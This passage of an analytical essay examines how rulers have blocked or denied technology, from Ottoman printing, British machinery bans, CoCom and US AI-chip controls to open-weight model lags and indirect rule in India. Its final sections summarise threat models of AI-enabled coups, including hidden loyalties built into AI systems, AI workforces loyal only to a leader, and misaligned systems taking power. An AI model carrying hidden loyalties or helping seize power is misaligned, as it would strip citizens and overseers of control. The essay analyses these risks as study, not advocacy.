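It is doubtful, though, that the sultans ever banned printing. Many histories cite edicts of 1485 and 1515, one of which supposedly threatened printers with death, but Coşgel and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has produced either document. The historian Kathryn Schwartz argues that the story came from early modern Europeans who wanted to explain what they saw as Ottoman inadequacy (abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Did Ottoman Sultans ban print?*, 2023). According to her former teacher Ann Blair (2023), Schwartz traced it to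 a French book of 1584 by André Thevet, an unreliable traveller who offered no evidence. Schwartz found only two decrees by sultans about printing. One, from 1588, protected European booksellers who sold books in Arabic, and the other, from 1727, authorized İbrahim Müteferrika to print in Istanbul.

Coşgel and colleagues infer from indirect evidence that the Ottomans restricted printing in Arabic script. Müteferrika petitioned for permission to print, and the wording of the sultan's reply suggests that something had been hidden until then. Jews had run a press in Istanbul since 1493 and Armenians since the 1560s, so the skills were available. But a printer might seek the sultan's approval as advertising, and Schwartz concluded that Müteferrika used the decree this way. A press in Aleppo, inside the empire, was also printing Christian books in Arabic script in 1706, two decades before the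 supposed ban ended.

Weak demand is the main alternative explanation for the Ottomans' late adoption of printing. Historians put Ottoman literacy at about 2 or 3 per cent as late as 1800, compared with 10 to 30 per cent in Western Europe in the sixteenth century, and wages were lower too. Coşgel and colleagues reply that printing would still have raised output somewhat, since people would surely have bought the Qur'an. They add that literacy was low partly because there were few books.

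Events after 1727 give some support to the demand explanation. Müteferrika published only 17 books before illness stopped him in 1743, and other printers added 16 by the end of the century. Ayalon's *The Arabic Print Revolution* describes his venture as an accident in a setting that was not ready for it. This evidence is imperfect because, until 1802, the authorities did not allow printers to publish Islamic religious works, which were probably the easiest to sell. Yet of the 278 books that new presses published in the decade after 1831, only 60 were on religion. Most of the growth therefore came in subjects that were already allowed before 1802, and it probably owed a good deal to the state's own demand for schoolbooks and official publications.

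The ulema's later conduct also complicates the argument. Başaran (2023), in *Reconsidering the Role of Ulema and Scribal Actors in the Ottoman Transition*, shows that they checked and proofread books for Müteferrika's press, and that senior judges helped to revive it after his death. The ulema were therefore probably not inherently opposed to printing, though this doesn't show what their predecessors thought in 1500. Coşgel and colleagues hold that the ulema had already lost much of their power to confer legitimacy by the early eighteenth century, which would have made printing less dangerous to the sultan. The historical record would look much the same whether the sultan feared the press or the public had little use for it, so printing is weaker evidence for deliberate blocking than its fame suggests.

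### Guns and foreign ships in Japan

Karnofsky's example of Japan, which almost entirely suppressed guns before the American fleet arrived in 1853, appears to fit the replacement effect well. The Tokugawa shoguns, Japan's military rulers, had come to power after a long civil war and mainly wanted to prevent another. Acemoglu and Robinson interpret their severe limits on foreign trade as a calculated way to prolong the regime. They don't discuss guns, but the same reasoning applies. Guns in the hands of the great lords, the daimyo, could have restarted the civil war, and no foreign enemy was pressing the shoguns to keep up. The Ottoman sultans, by contrast, had strong enemies abroad and could give guns to their own troops.

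However, peace itself might explain much of the retreat from guns. Lords with nobody to fight would have bought fewer guns whatever the shoguns wanted. To count the case as blocking rather than another example of weak demand, one would need to show that the government kept guns from people who still wanted them.

Japan's response after 1853 is easier to interpret. The government that replaced the shoguns in 1868 quickly stripped the regional lords (daimyo) of power. It left much of industry to a few wealthy families with close ties to the state and adopted a constitution that kept the ruling group in control. This suggests that a ruler who fears the political effects of a technology may be able to adopt it and decide who profits from it. Such a ruler has less need to block the technology, though this doesn't help the people the ruler excludes.

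### A ruler with no foreign rivals

A dominant order would not face the pressure that changed Russian and Japanese policy, but if it were also safe at home, it would have less to gain from blocking. Whether it blocked might depend on whether adopting the technology could threaten its power, as the two most secure rulers in the table illustrate. Neither can lose power if he blocks. The ruler with an advantage of 0.3 could lose it if he adopts, so he blocks, while the ruler with an advantage of 0.5 is safe either way and adopts.

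In the basic model, this ruler's block is also permanent, because nobody ever replaces him. A society under a blocking ruler normally advances a little with each replacement, since every newcomer adopts the technology. Whether a dominant order would freeze technology depends less on how secure it is now than on whether it would stay secure after inventions it can't foresee. An order whose AI systems could contain any human challenge would be safer than one that relied on keeping a particular weapon or kind of AI to itself.

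The order would also gain much less from its subjects' inventions than a tsar stood to gain from railways. If it already has far better technology, a better pump in a pre-AI society adds almost nothing to its revenue. If the gain in the simplified rule is 0.1 instead of 10, and power is still worth 100, any rise of more than 0.001 in the chance of replacement justifies blocking. Rulers who expected to govern for thousands of years might value power at much more than 100, which would lower the threshold further. Even a very secure order might then block an invention over a remote danger. The cost of enforcing a ban, which Coşgel and colleagues add to their model, would discourage blocking, but AI surveillance could reduce that cost.

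These considerations favour banning only technologies that could plausibly help someone overthrow the order, such as weapons, private communications and AI. The list would be longer while the order still depended on human soldiers and taxpayers.

Local rulers might block more new technology than the dominant order itself would. If the order forbade wars between pre-AI societies but left each government to deal with its own subjects, a local ruler would have no invader to fear, though he could still lose power in a revolt. Acemoglu and Robinson would most expect a ruler to block technology in this situation. If the order also protected him from revolt, he would have less reason to block it, but his subjects would have no way to remove him if he did.

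## Keeping technology from outsiders

A leading power that keeps a technology from outsiders can still use it, whereas a ruler who blocks an invention at home must do without it. Denial therefore suits a power that wants to preserve its lead and does not object to its own progress.

A government trying to keep a technology from outsiders starts with a bottleneck, which is something they need, cannot yet make and can get from only a few suppliers. It may be skilled people, machines, a material such as highly enriched uranium, or knowledge such as plans or software. The government bans or licenses its export and then has to stop people from evading the rule. Its own firms lose sales, and their former customers gain a reason to make the thing themselves. The government can fail at any of these points, for example by guarding machines when outsiders already have the knowledge.

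The effect of denial also depends on whether it delays a rival or stops it. The National Academies' 1987 report *An Assessment of U.S. National Security Export Controls* says American controls are meant to "prevent or delay" improvements in the Soviet bloc's forces. Suppose a leader's technology improves by 5 per cent a year and denial keeps an outsider exactly ten years behind. The outsider also improves by 5 per cent a year, and the leader is always about 1.6 times as advanced, so the outsider stagnates in neither absolute nor relative terms. To cause relative stagnation, denial would have to lengthen the delay year after year. However, a fixed delay leaves a wider gap when technology improves faster. If both improved by 30 per cent a year, a ten-year delay would leave the leader almost 14 times as advanced.

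The best-documented controls all leaked:

| Controls | What leaked | Main routes |
|---|---|---|
| British bans on emigrating artisans (to 1824) and exported machinery (to 1843) | Skilled workers, machines, production methods | Foreign recruiters, false oaths, smuggling through major ports |
| Western controls on the Soviet bloc, from 1949 | Machine tools, computers, technical documents | Spies, illegal sales, re-export through third countries, legal purchases elsewhere |
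| US controls on AI chips, from 2022 | Computing time and, allegedly, the chips themselves | Rental from data centres in third countries, suspected diversion |

### Artisans and machines in industrial Britain

Eighteenth-century Britain had textile and metalworking methods that other countries wanted, and Parliament tried to keep both the machines and the people who understood them at home. *Damming the Flood* (Jeremy, 1977) lists textile statutes from 1695 onwards. An Act of 1718, which some histories date to 1719, covered the metal trades too, and one of 1786 added equipment for making paper, glass, pottery and leather goods. In 1799 Parliament extended the rules against luring skilled workers abroad to cover coal miners.

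According to an official notice in The Gazette, the ban on exporting cotton, steel and iron machinery also covered parts, models and plans. According to another notice, a ship's captain who knowingly took forbidden tools aboard would forfeit £100. The officer who seized the tools kept half the proceeds of their sale.

But enforcement was poor. *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution*, a commentary on Jeremy's study, reports that smugglers loaded heavy machinery at major ports and could buy insurance against discovery. British officials abroad rarely identified offenders. One exception was an energetic consul in Philadelphia, who once carried his reports to a British ship himself so that American merchants couldn't intercept them.

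Workers could lie about their trade. When Samuel Mearbeck reached Boston with his cutlery tools, customs officers asked how he had left England without swearing a false oath. He replied with a line from the satirist Samuel Butler, to the effect that an oath belongs to whoever imposes it. In January 1817 he told his mother that the officers had laughed and written it down. Jeremy found few documented cases like this, but successful liars had little reason to leave a record. *Industrial Espionage and Technology Transfer* describes how France kept recruiting British workers and acquiring British machines despite the law.

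While the bans were in force, much of the technology went from depending on individual artisans to depending on small teams of specialized workers, and later on machine tools. Parliament let artisans emigrate from 1824 but restricted machinery exports until 1843, so a mechanic could legally go abroad and build the machines that his old employer was forbidden to sell there. A speaker in an 1826 Commons debate, recorded in UK Parliament's *Exportation of machinery*, complained that firms could not fill orders worth £20,000 while the most skilful artisans were emigrating to supply the same articles. Babbage wrote in his nineteenth-century essay *On the Exportation of Machinery* that the ban sacrificed the people who made machines to the people who used them.

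It is hard to tell how much delay the laws caused. According to Grace's Guide's *Expatriate British Engineers in the Industrial Revolution*, foreigners who bought a British machine or learned its design often still needed experienced workers to make progress. Some delay would therefore have occurred without any law. Jeremy's *British Textile Technology Transmission to the United States* attributes the timing of adoption in the Philadelphia region to market forces and technical constraints, as well as to efforts to help or hinder the transfer. He judges that the export policy became increasingly contradictory and impossible to enforce.

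The Iron Act of 1750 worked differently because it applied to people Parliament already governed. It encouraged the American colonies to send raw iron to Britain, but forbade them to build new slitting mills, steel furnaces or forges with tilt hammers. A colonist who had the workers, the ore and the design still could not lawfully open a new mill. The Act depended on British rule, so it stopped applying to the thirteen colonies after independence.

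### Modern firearms in Africa

In July 1890 European and other governments agreed in Brussels to keep modern guns out of most of Africa. The agreement, which The London Gazette printed in 1892, covered the area between 20° north and 22° south, roughly from the Sahara to the Limpopo River. Importers had to deposit firearms in state-controlled warehouses. Officials could release rifles, magazine guns and breech-loaders only to government forces, travellers and individuals who could guarantee not to pass them on. They registered and marked each gun released to an individual, and its owner needed a five-year licence.

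The Brussels Act banned the trade in modern firearms across much of Africa but allowed the trade in flintlocks and ordinary gunpowder to continue. Colonial troops could carry repeating rifles, while most Africans could lawfully buy only a type of gun that European armies had given up about half a century earlier. The signatories justified the ban by citing the role of firearms in the slave trade and in wars between African peoples. Whatever their motives, the Act is unusually close to a technological freeze, because it aimed to hold outsiders at a particular stage of technology.

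The gun ban did not fully succeed. The signatories promised to apply it only as far as the state of their frontiers allowed. Ethiopia, well inside the zone, defeated an Italian army at Adwa in 1896 with large numbers of modern rifles, some of which it had obtained before the Act came into force in 1891. Elsewhere in the zone, the signatories were conquering the territories, so it is difficult to separate the effect of the ban from that of conquest.

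### The Soviet bloc

A country can rarely block outsiders' access to a bottleneck technology on its own. After the Second World War, the recovering countries of Western Europe, and later Japan, became possible sources of advanced technology for the Soviet Union. President Truman therefore sent his commerce secretary to Europe to enlist help in restricting exports, according to the National Academies. This led to the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which began in 1949 and whose decisions did not bind its members.

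Soviet officials answered with an organized buying and spying programme. The National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) describes how the Military Industrial Commission listed what Soviet industry needed and the intelligence services then looked for suppliers. Between 1976 and 1980 the programme met more than 3,500 separate requirements. The Soviets estimated that about 70 per cent of the items they acquired in the West were subject to export controls. Much of this evidence comes from "Farewell", a KGB officer who gave the West details of the programme in 1981.

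Some individual leaks mattered a good deal. In 1983 and 1984 the Soviet Union bought high-precision milling machines from Toshiba Machine in Japan, with electronic controls from the Norwegian firm Kongsberg. The machines allowed it to mass-produce quieter propellers, which made its submarines harder to track. Merton, in *Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today*, values the sale at $17 million. He considers the widely quoted damage estimate of $30 billion exaggerated, because it assumed the United States would have to replace its whole fleet of nuclear submarines.

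By 1990 most successful acquisitions no longer involved spies. A buyer in a third country could import a machine lawfully and resell it, sometimes without unloading it. Many third countries lacked the staff and penalties to stop this, and some did not share CoCom's fear of the Soviet Union. Firms in Taiwan and South Korea also made personal computers that anyone could buy, and CoCom had little power over products its members had not made.

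Despite all this, the Soviet Union did not catch up. *Finding Common Ground* put it at least five to ten years behind in most key technologies. The United States led in 15 of 20 military technologies in 1990, up from 13 in 1986, although the Soviet Union had taken the lead in two.

The Soviet economy probably explains the country's technological lag better than export controls do. Merton cites a 1986 CIA report that put Soviet semiconductors eight to nine years behind, judged export controls only "possibly" a factor, and placed more blame on Soviet production and management. Years after Xerox sold the Soviet Union 4,000 photocopiers, a 1975 survey found many of them unused, while 85 per cent of design offices still copied drawings by hand. ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* draws on Soviet archives to make a similar point about computers, which rival Soviet institutions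 fought over and used badly. A country that cannot spread the technology it already has gains little from a stolen machine, unless that machine solves one urgent problem, as Toshiba's did. Soviet weapons in service were often effective despite the gap, because the state concentrated its resources on them.

Controls also hurt the countries that imposed them. Merton reports that the American share of the commercial satellite market fell from 73 per cent in 1995 to 25 per cent in 2005, and blames restrictions Congress introduced in a 1999 law. Part of the fall may have come before the law, since his figures start four years earlier.

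### Chips as the bottleneck for AI

Developers need large numbers of specialized chips to train and run the strongest AI systems, and the United States has restricted China's access to these chips since October 2022. A year later, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also barred exports of the chips to third countries for companies headquartered in China. The rule did not specify whether it covered data centres that kept the chips and rented out their computing power to such companies.

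Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became leading importers of AI chips, and data centres there rented computing power to Chinese firms (National Law Review, *BIS Buys a New Toaster*, 2026). The Institute for Progress, a think tank, forecasts that this remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027 (Singh, *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*). American officials also suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, of diverting Nvidia chips into China (ETV Bharat, *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access*, 2026).

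American policy changed direction several times. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide and controlled some model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system. In May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. A new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. According to BIS (2026), it was meant to prevent the use of remote computing to get around the limits on physical shipments.

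Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out the main test. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million units of processing performance to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. An Nvidia H100, a leading chip of 2022, counts for about 15,800 units, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. Linked data centres count together, which should stop a provider from avoiding the threshold by splitting a large customer between sites. Most shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence too. According to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026), BIS also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with consequences such as import restrictions. This is a stronger form of the pressure that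 CoCom's members put on third countries.

The same rule removed the control on model weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Chips are much easier to police than weights, because anyone with access to a file of weights can copy it perfectly, while making a chip requires a factory that very few companies can build. *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution* similarly contrasts chips with the spinning jenny, which was simple to reproduce, and adds that many foreign firms now obey American rules for fear of penalties. The United States therefore has firmer control over chips than Britain had over its machines, but it is too early to say whether the new rule will close the gap that renting opened.

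### Restricted models and the open-weight lag

A developer can sell access to an AI model while keeping its weights. Customers of such a closed model send requests through an interface, so the developer can watch for misuse, ban users, keep some abilities for an approved group or withdraw the model. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, run them privately and remove the safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies.

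These differences matter most for hacking, where the same skill can repair a system or break into it. In every round of testing by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the most capable models have been closed models. If their developers restrict access, defenders can use them to find and fix weaknesses before attackers can download a comparable model. How long that head start lasts depends on how quickly open-weight models catch up.

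Epoch AI, a research group, reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones in general ability by an average of four months since January. For example, Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 151.6 on Epoch's index of capabilities in April 2026, slightly below the 153.5 that Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had scored five months earlier. Epoch AI had previously estimated the average lag at three months, so the gap had widened slightly.

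By July 2026, open-weight models had narrowed the gap with frontier models in hacking specifically. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts their lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. The open-weight GLM-5.2 did about as well on 70 short tasks as a closed model released four months earlier. In longer tests on simulated networks, including a 32-step attack on a company that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. The simulated networks had no active defenders, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities.

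A lag in months compares an open-weight model with past closed models, so it cannot show whether open-weight models will match the latest advance. AISI measured unusually large jumps in hacking ability in two closed models from April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and said its results did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat them. The next major test gave some reason to doubt that they would. Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Public tests may also make open-weight models look closer to closed ones than they are, since *How far behind are open models* finds that the gap is almost twice as large on private tests.

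None of these figures measures how much denying outsiders technology holds them back. Several leading open-weight developers are Chinese companies that face the chip controls but may have rented restricted chips abroad, and nobody knows how far behind they would be if the controls didn't exist or had no gaps. The open-weight lag also depends on some developers choosing to publish their weights. If they stopped, outsiders who couldn't train a model themselves would have nothing newer than the last one they had downloaded.

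### What AI changes

When an eighteenth-century mechanic emigrated, he took his skill with him. A company that rents out AI can sell the results of a skill while keeping the skill on its own computers, and it can end the service at any time. Outsiders might use excellent engineering advice for years without learning to produce it themselves.

Developers can still copy much of a stronger model's ability at a fraction of the cost by training a new model on its answers, a method called distillation. The Decoder's article suggests that distillation may help to explain Kimi K3's weakness at hacking. This would make sense if distillation mainly transfers abilities that the stronger model is allowed to show, since closed models often refuse requests for attacks. If so, restricting an ability to a few approved users would also make it harder to copy.

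AI could help with enforcement as well. CoCom depended on third countries whose officials were too few and too poorly funded to trace a machine through a chain of front companies. Software that could read every shipping record and company register might trace it cheaply, though smugglers could use similar software to create more convincing front companies.

AI may matter most after a technology has leaked. Experienced workers were scarce in the countries that copied Britain, and Soviet industry made poor use of the machines it obtained. An AI system that could explain a stolen design, find the faults in a new factory and train its staff would remove much of this difficulty. It would also cost little to run. AISI estimates that a long run on its simulated networks costs about $85 with the closed models it used for comparison, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. However, a society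 that relied on such a system would be starting to run on AI, so a pre-AI society that rejected AI on principle could not take this route.

### Could exclusion be permanent?

The historical cases suggest that restrictions can delay outsiders' access to technology, usually for an uncertain length of time, but none of them shows permanent exclusion. Britain kept its bans for more than a century before lifting them. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, which summarizes a RAND study that simulated denial policies, also observes that past technological leads have always eroded. But every power in these cases had rivals, and most leaks went through those rivals or through neutral countries. French agents recruited British workers, third countries resold machines to the Soviet Union, and data centres in Malaysia rented computing power to Chinese firms.

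A dominant order would have no rivals to supply outsiders, and lost trade might matter little to it if it could make everything it wanted. It could therefore probably keep its machines and AI systems from pre-AI societies for much longer than Britain or CoCom managed. But this would cut off only the technology the order itself supplies, so outsiders who kept their own engineers could continue to improve their technology and might eventually reinvent some of what they had been refused.

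To prevent that, the order would have to forbid outsiders from building technology as well as buying it. The Iron Act did this to colonies that Parliament ruled, and the Brussels Act relied on officials who could inspect a warehouse and refuse to release a rifle. Permanent exclusion would therefore require authority inside the excluded societies, or at least constant observation of their workshops, and a power with that much control would already govern them to a considerable extent.

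## How a dominant power replaces older forms of government

To gain authority inside other societies, a dominant order would first have to deal with their existing governments. Past dominant powers have sometimes abolished such governments and sometimes kept them with fewer responsibilities. The choice affects technology because it determines who decides whether a district gets schools and roads, and whether a guild may keep a new machine out of a town.

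### Annexation and indirect rule in India

The British in India used both methods. Iyer's *Direct versus Indirect Colonial Rule in India* (2010) divides the country into 415 modern districts, of which the British annexed 269. They conquered 176 of these, and Indian rulers ceded or granted another 61, usually because of unpaid debts or tribute.

Victories in 1817 and 1818 made the East India Company the strongest power in the subcontinent, so it had less need to fight for territory. Under the "doctrine of lapse", Lord Dalhousie, governor-general from 1848 to 1856, refused to recognize adopted heirs and claimed any state whose ruler died without a natural one. Earlier administrators had usually accepted adoptions. Between 1836 and 1847 fifteen rulers died without natural heirs, and the British annexed only one of their states for that reason. Eight more died in Dalhousie's time, and he recommended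 annexing all their states. The British kept four. Of the 34 districts they gained in those years, 16 came through lapse and only two by conquest.

Annexation almost stopped after 1857, when Indian soldiers in the British army mutinied. Many Indian rulers sent troops to help the British or protected Europeans in their territory. In 1858 Queen Victoria declared that Britain wanted no more land in India, and her government promised to recognize rulers' adopted heirs. The British kept to this policy until they left in 1947, perhaps partly because they had seen during the mutiny how useful these rulers could be.

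About 680 princely states remained in India in 1910, with 45 per cent of the land and 23 per cent of the people. Their rulers could not declare war, deal with other states or employ Europeans without British permission. Treaties limited the size of many of their armies, and most paid tribute, which took up to 28 per cent of revenue in the states Iyer studied. Otherwise the rulers raised their own taxes and ran their own courts and schools. The rule about employing Europeans presumably gave the British a say over which foreign engineers a prince could hire.

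The British could still depose a prince under indirect rule, and between 1858 and 1947 they did so in 21 of the 71 states in Iyer's data, usually in favour of a relative. Sometimes they put in an administrator or a council for a while before letting a prince rule again. Indirect rule gave the British control of the parts of government that could threaten them and left most of the daily work to others.

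### Abolition, compensation and competition

A conqueror can also keep a territory as it is and remove only its hereditary rulers. China's Qing dynasty did this in the south-west, especially in the 1720s and 1730s, under a policy called *gaitu guiliu*, which replaced native chiefs with officials whom the court appointed and moved from post to post. Such an official is easier to command than a chief because he has no local following, but he may not stay long enough to finish anything. In British India, two-thirds of district officers in 1936 had held their posts for less than a year.

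Japan's new rulers abolished the lords' domains by decree in 1871 and appointed governors. They gave the former lords incomes, which made the change easier to accept. The samurai, the lords' hereditary warriors, also lost their place in society. A government that could arm conscripts no longer had to bargain with a warrior class. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, observes that the world's most skilled swordsmen were no match for conscripted peasants with modern rifles and artillery.

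Rulers who give up power in return for compensation depend on the new government to keep paying it. India's princes signed their states over to India or Pakistan in 1947, some under threat of military action. The Indian government granted those who joined India annual incomes, called privy purses, as partial compensation for their lost revenue, but ended the payments in 1971. By then the princes had no armies or territory with which to enforce the agreement. A ruler who expects this has good reason to resist from the start, as the political replacement effect predicts.

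Older governments can also disappear because they compete badly. The political scientist Hendrik Spruyt argues that sovereign states displaced city leagues such as the Hanseatic League, and eventually city-states, partly because states were better at standardizing coins and measures and could make binding agreements for a whole territory. States also preferred to deal with other states. This explanation gives less weight to conquest than most do, though war certainly contributed.

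Competition between states doesn't necessarily favour the governments that treat people best. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) cites an argument by MacInnes and co-authors that an apparently useful invention can leave people worse off if it makes unequal kinds of state more competitive. Such competition could help a dominant order emerge, but it would end once no rivals remained.

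### French reforms in Germany

French armies brought new institutions to parts of Germany between 1792 and 1815. The older governments there had helped keep new technology out. Guilds had controlled most major urban occupations, and in Cologne and Aachen they had considerably delayed the adoption of new spinning and weaving machines. The French abolished the guilds and the lords' feudal rights in the Rhineland between 1795 and 1798. A reorganization that began in 1801 reduced Germany's hundreds of small states and free cities to fewer than 40.

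Acemoglu, Cantoni and colleagues (2011), in *The Consequences of Radical Reform*, tried to measure the effect of French rule on growth. They compared 19 German states and provinces by the number of years each had spent under it. They built an index from the dates of several reforms, including the abolition of serfdom, the end of the guilds and a civil code that made people equal before the law. Their main measure of prosperity was the share of people living in towns of more than 5,000, and they checked it against industrial employment in 64 districts.

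Some German states reformed without being occupied. Baden, for example, adopted a version of the French code in 1810. If such states reformed because they were already doing well, simply comparing them with states that did not reform would overstate the effect of the reforms. Acemoglu and his co-authors therefore used years of French rule to predict how much each place reformed, then tested whether the predicted reform was associated with later growth. This method works only if the French did not choose places with better prospects. The researchers defend this assumption by arguing that France wanted safer borders and hoped to spread its revolution, and that almost nobody in 1800 could have foreseen which regions would industrialize.

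Acemoglu and colleagues found that the occupied areas urbanized faster, especially after 1850, and saw no sign that the reforms did harm. Kopsidis and Bromley (2016), in *The French revolution and German industrialization*, argue that the study misdates the reforms and that its model explains nothing once the dates are corrected. They also consider the variable that counts years of reform flawed. In their view, coal and industries that existed before the Revolution explain the pattern well enough, and the French reforms, which often lasted only three to six years, were too brief to have large effects decades later.

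Some reforms outlasted French rule. The Rhineland kept its French codes after most of it passed to Prussia, while the rulers who returned to Hanover, Brunswick and Hesse-Kassel reversed most of the changes. But the estimate of how abolishing guilds affected German growth compares only 19 places, so correcting a few dates can change it, and it relies on town populations, which are an indirect measure of technology. The evidence that guilds kept textile machines out of particular cities is stronger.

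### Direct and indirect rule compared

In India, foreign rule seems to have been worse for public services where it was more direct. A simple comparison is misleading because the British chose land with more rain and less bare rock for direct rule, and those districts had better harvests after independence.

Iyer used the doctrine of lapse to get around the problem. Whether a ruler happened to die without a natural heir between 1848 and 1856 was largely a matter of chance, and it should not affect the number of roads in his district 130 years later unless it led to British rule. Among districts that the British had not annexed before 1848, such a death raised the probability of direct rule by about 67 percentage points. Districts where it happened had roads in about 13.4 percentage points fewer villages, on average, in the 1981 and 1991 censuses. The estimated effect of British rule is the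 second figure divided by the first:

13.4 ÷ 0.67 ≈ 20 percentage points.

This is a large difference, since only 43 per cent of villages in the full sample had roads. By the same method, direct rule left 37 per cent fewer villages with middle schools and 70 per cent fewer with the smallest kind of health centre. Poverty and infant mortality were also higher. The apparent advantage in farming disappeared, as directly ruled districts had sown only about 5 percentage points more of their cereal land with new high-yielding seeds, a difference that could be due to chance.

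Iyer's explanation is that the rulers had different incentives. A typical princely state had four or five kings between 1858 and 1947, while British India had 24 governors-general, so a king had more time to benefit from a school or a road. The British could also depose a king for governing badly, whereas a poor British administrator usually just moved to another district. States where the British did depose a ruler had no clear advantage over directly ruled areas, which suggests that good government mattered more than having an Indian king.

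The result depends on the deaths of only eight rulers, and when Iyer compared districts only within the same modern Indian state, most of the overall gap in public services disappeared. She also looked at districts whose rulers died without heirs after 1858, when such deaths no longer led to annexation. These districts had no significant shortage of most services, as her explanation requires, but they did have fewer primary schools. The study also cannot show what would have happened if the British had never ruled India.

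Iyer and Weir (2024), in *The Colonial Legacy in India*, repeated the analysis with later censuses. The table gives the estimated percentage-point difference between directly ruled and princely districts in the share of villages with each facility.

| Facility | 1991 | 2001 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle school | −8.8 | −8.0 | −0.6 |
| Small health centre | −6.3 | −5.0 | −2.9 |
| Road | −20.4 | −10.4 | +0.6 |

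Iyer and Weir conclude that the gaps had closed by 2001, because none of the differences was statistically significant in that year. This is too strong for schools and roads, where the estimated gaps were still 8 and 10 points and were not significant only because the estimates were imprecise. By 2011 both gaps were close to zero. Iyer and Weir attribute the narrowing to government programmes that aimed to give every district the same basic services.

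Other studies of direct rule have found conflicting effects. Kundu and Vats (2021) estimate that investment is 8 to 10 per cent lower in areas the British ruled directly, while some of the studies that Iyer and Weir review find more private investment and less land inequality there.

The clearest evidence about technology comes from differences within British territory. In some areas the British made a landlord responsible for the taxes of a village or group of villages, and in others they dealt with individual farmers or whole villages. The landlord areas were more productive under colonial rule, but they fell behind when high-yielding seeds reached India in the late 1960s, two decades after independence. Their use of the new rice and wheat seeds later nearly caught up, but between 1988 and 2011 yields of 13 major crops were still about 20 per cent higher outside the landlord areas. The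 colonial tax arrangement was apparently still slowing the spread of farming methods long after British rule ended.

### How AI could make a seizure of power easier

All these powers depended on people who could refuse to obey, as Indian soldiers did in 1857. *AI-enabled coups* points out that even dictators still depend on such people.

Suppose a plot succeeds only if everyone in it obeys, and each person independently has a 95 per cent chance of doing so. The chance that everyone obeys is about 8 per cent if the plot needs 50 people and 77 per cent if it needs five. Real conspirators influence one another, so the actual figures would differ, but a plotter who can replace most of the people with machines has fewer refusals to worry about. Copies of one AI system would also tend to behave alike. If the first copy obeyed an illegal order, the rest probably would too, but a refusal might leave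 the plotter with nobody to carry it out.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, consider AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, planning and hacking. They think the likeliest plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the most advanced AI projects, and that even established democracies would be at risk. They identify three dangers:

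- Leaders could replace staff whose loyalties are divided with an AI workforce loyal only to them.
- Someone could build a hidden loyalty into an AI system during its development, and a government might then install that system in its army without knowing.
- A few officials could keep the most powerful systems to themselves and build up their position until nobody could stop them.

Wiblin (2025), in *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group*, distinguishes three ways AI could enable a coup. A group could take over an existing army or create a private force of AI-controlled weapons, or an elected leader could gradually remove checks and balances. The last would be hardest to recognize because each step might look like ordinary politics.

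A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argues that someone who seized power with AI would have to trust it, since they could not easily use people to control it at the same time. Misaligned systems could then take power for themselves. That risk might deter a careful plotter, but not one who misjudged how loyal the systems were, and the country could end up under an AI system that nobody meant to put in charge.

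### How governments could lose touch with people without a coup

Citizens can lose control of a government without anyone seizing power. Kulveit, Douglas and their co-authors argue that states serve people reasonably well largely because they need people's taxes, work and military service. This dependence encouraged governments to educate their people and extend political rights. If AI did most of the work, a government could neglect its citizens with much less harm to itself, even if every AI system did exactly what its users asked.

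AI could make governments less dependent on taxing workers. Workers receive about 60 per cent of national income in the United States. If the government took 30 per cent of all income, it would collect 18 dollars from workers and 12 from owners of capital out of every 100 dollars earned. If AI reduced the workers' share to 10 per cent, the government would still collect 30 dollars, but only 3 would come from workers. A general strike would then threaten a tenth of tax revenue, down from 60 per cent.

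Governments would have strong reasons to let AI replace their officials. An AI official could work without rest and would not build a following of its own. A country that kept people in these jobs might fall behind one that did not. Courts and parliaments could keep meeting while AI systems drafted the laws, advised the politicians and interpreted the results. Kulveit and colleagues point out that solutions in one area can create problems in another. For instance, if the state supported people who had lost their wages, they would come to rely on it at the same time as it stopped needing them.

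In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than before but have less and less say. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet even basic needs because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. These are different from relative and absolute stagnation. People with almost no political power could still get better medicine every year, and an AI economy could advance quickly while the people outside it went hungry.

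Carvalho makes a similar argument about democracy. In the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, he writes, European elites gave up wealth and power partly because unrest threatened them and disrupted industry, and because they benefited from educated, healthy workers. Even a feudal lord needed peasants to grow his food and a blacksmith on his estate. With capable robots, a rich family that owns a car factory could switch it to making household robots and live from its own land. The family would buy and sell little, so the government would have few transactions to tax.

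He also describes how ownership could become concentrated. Governments that feared falling behind abroad might exempt AI companies from ordinary regulations and give them money and protection. The companies could then buy suppliers, or raise their prices once other businesses had dismissed their staff and come to depend on AI. They could also threaten to withhold AI from a firm or a whole country, gaining the kind of power over outsiders that a state gains by denying them technology.

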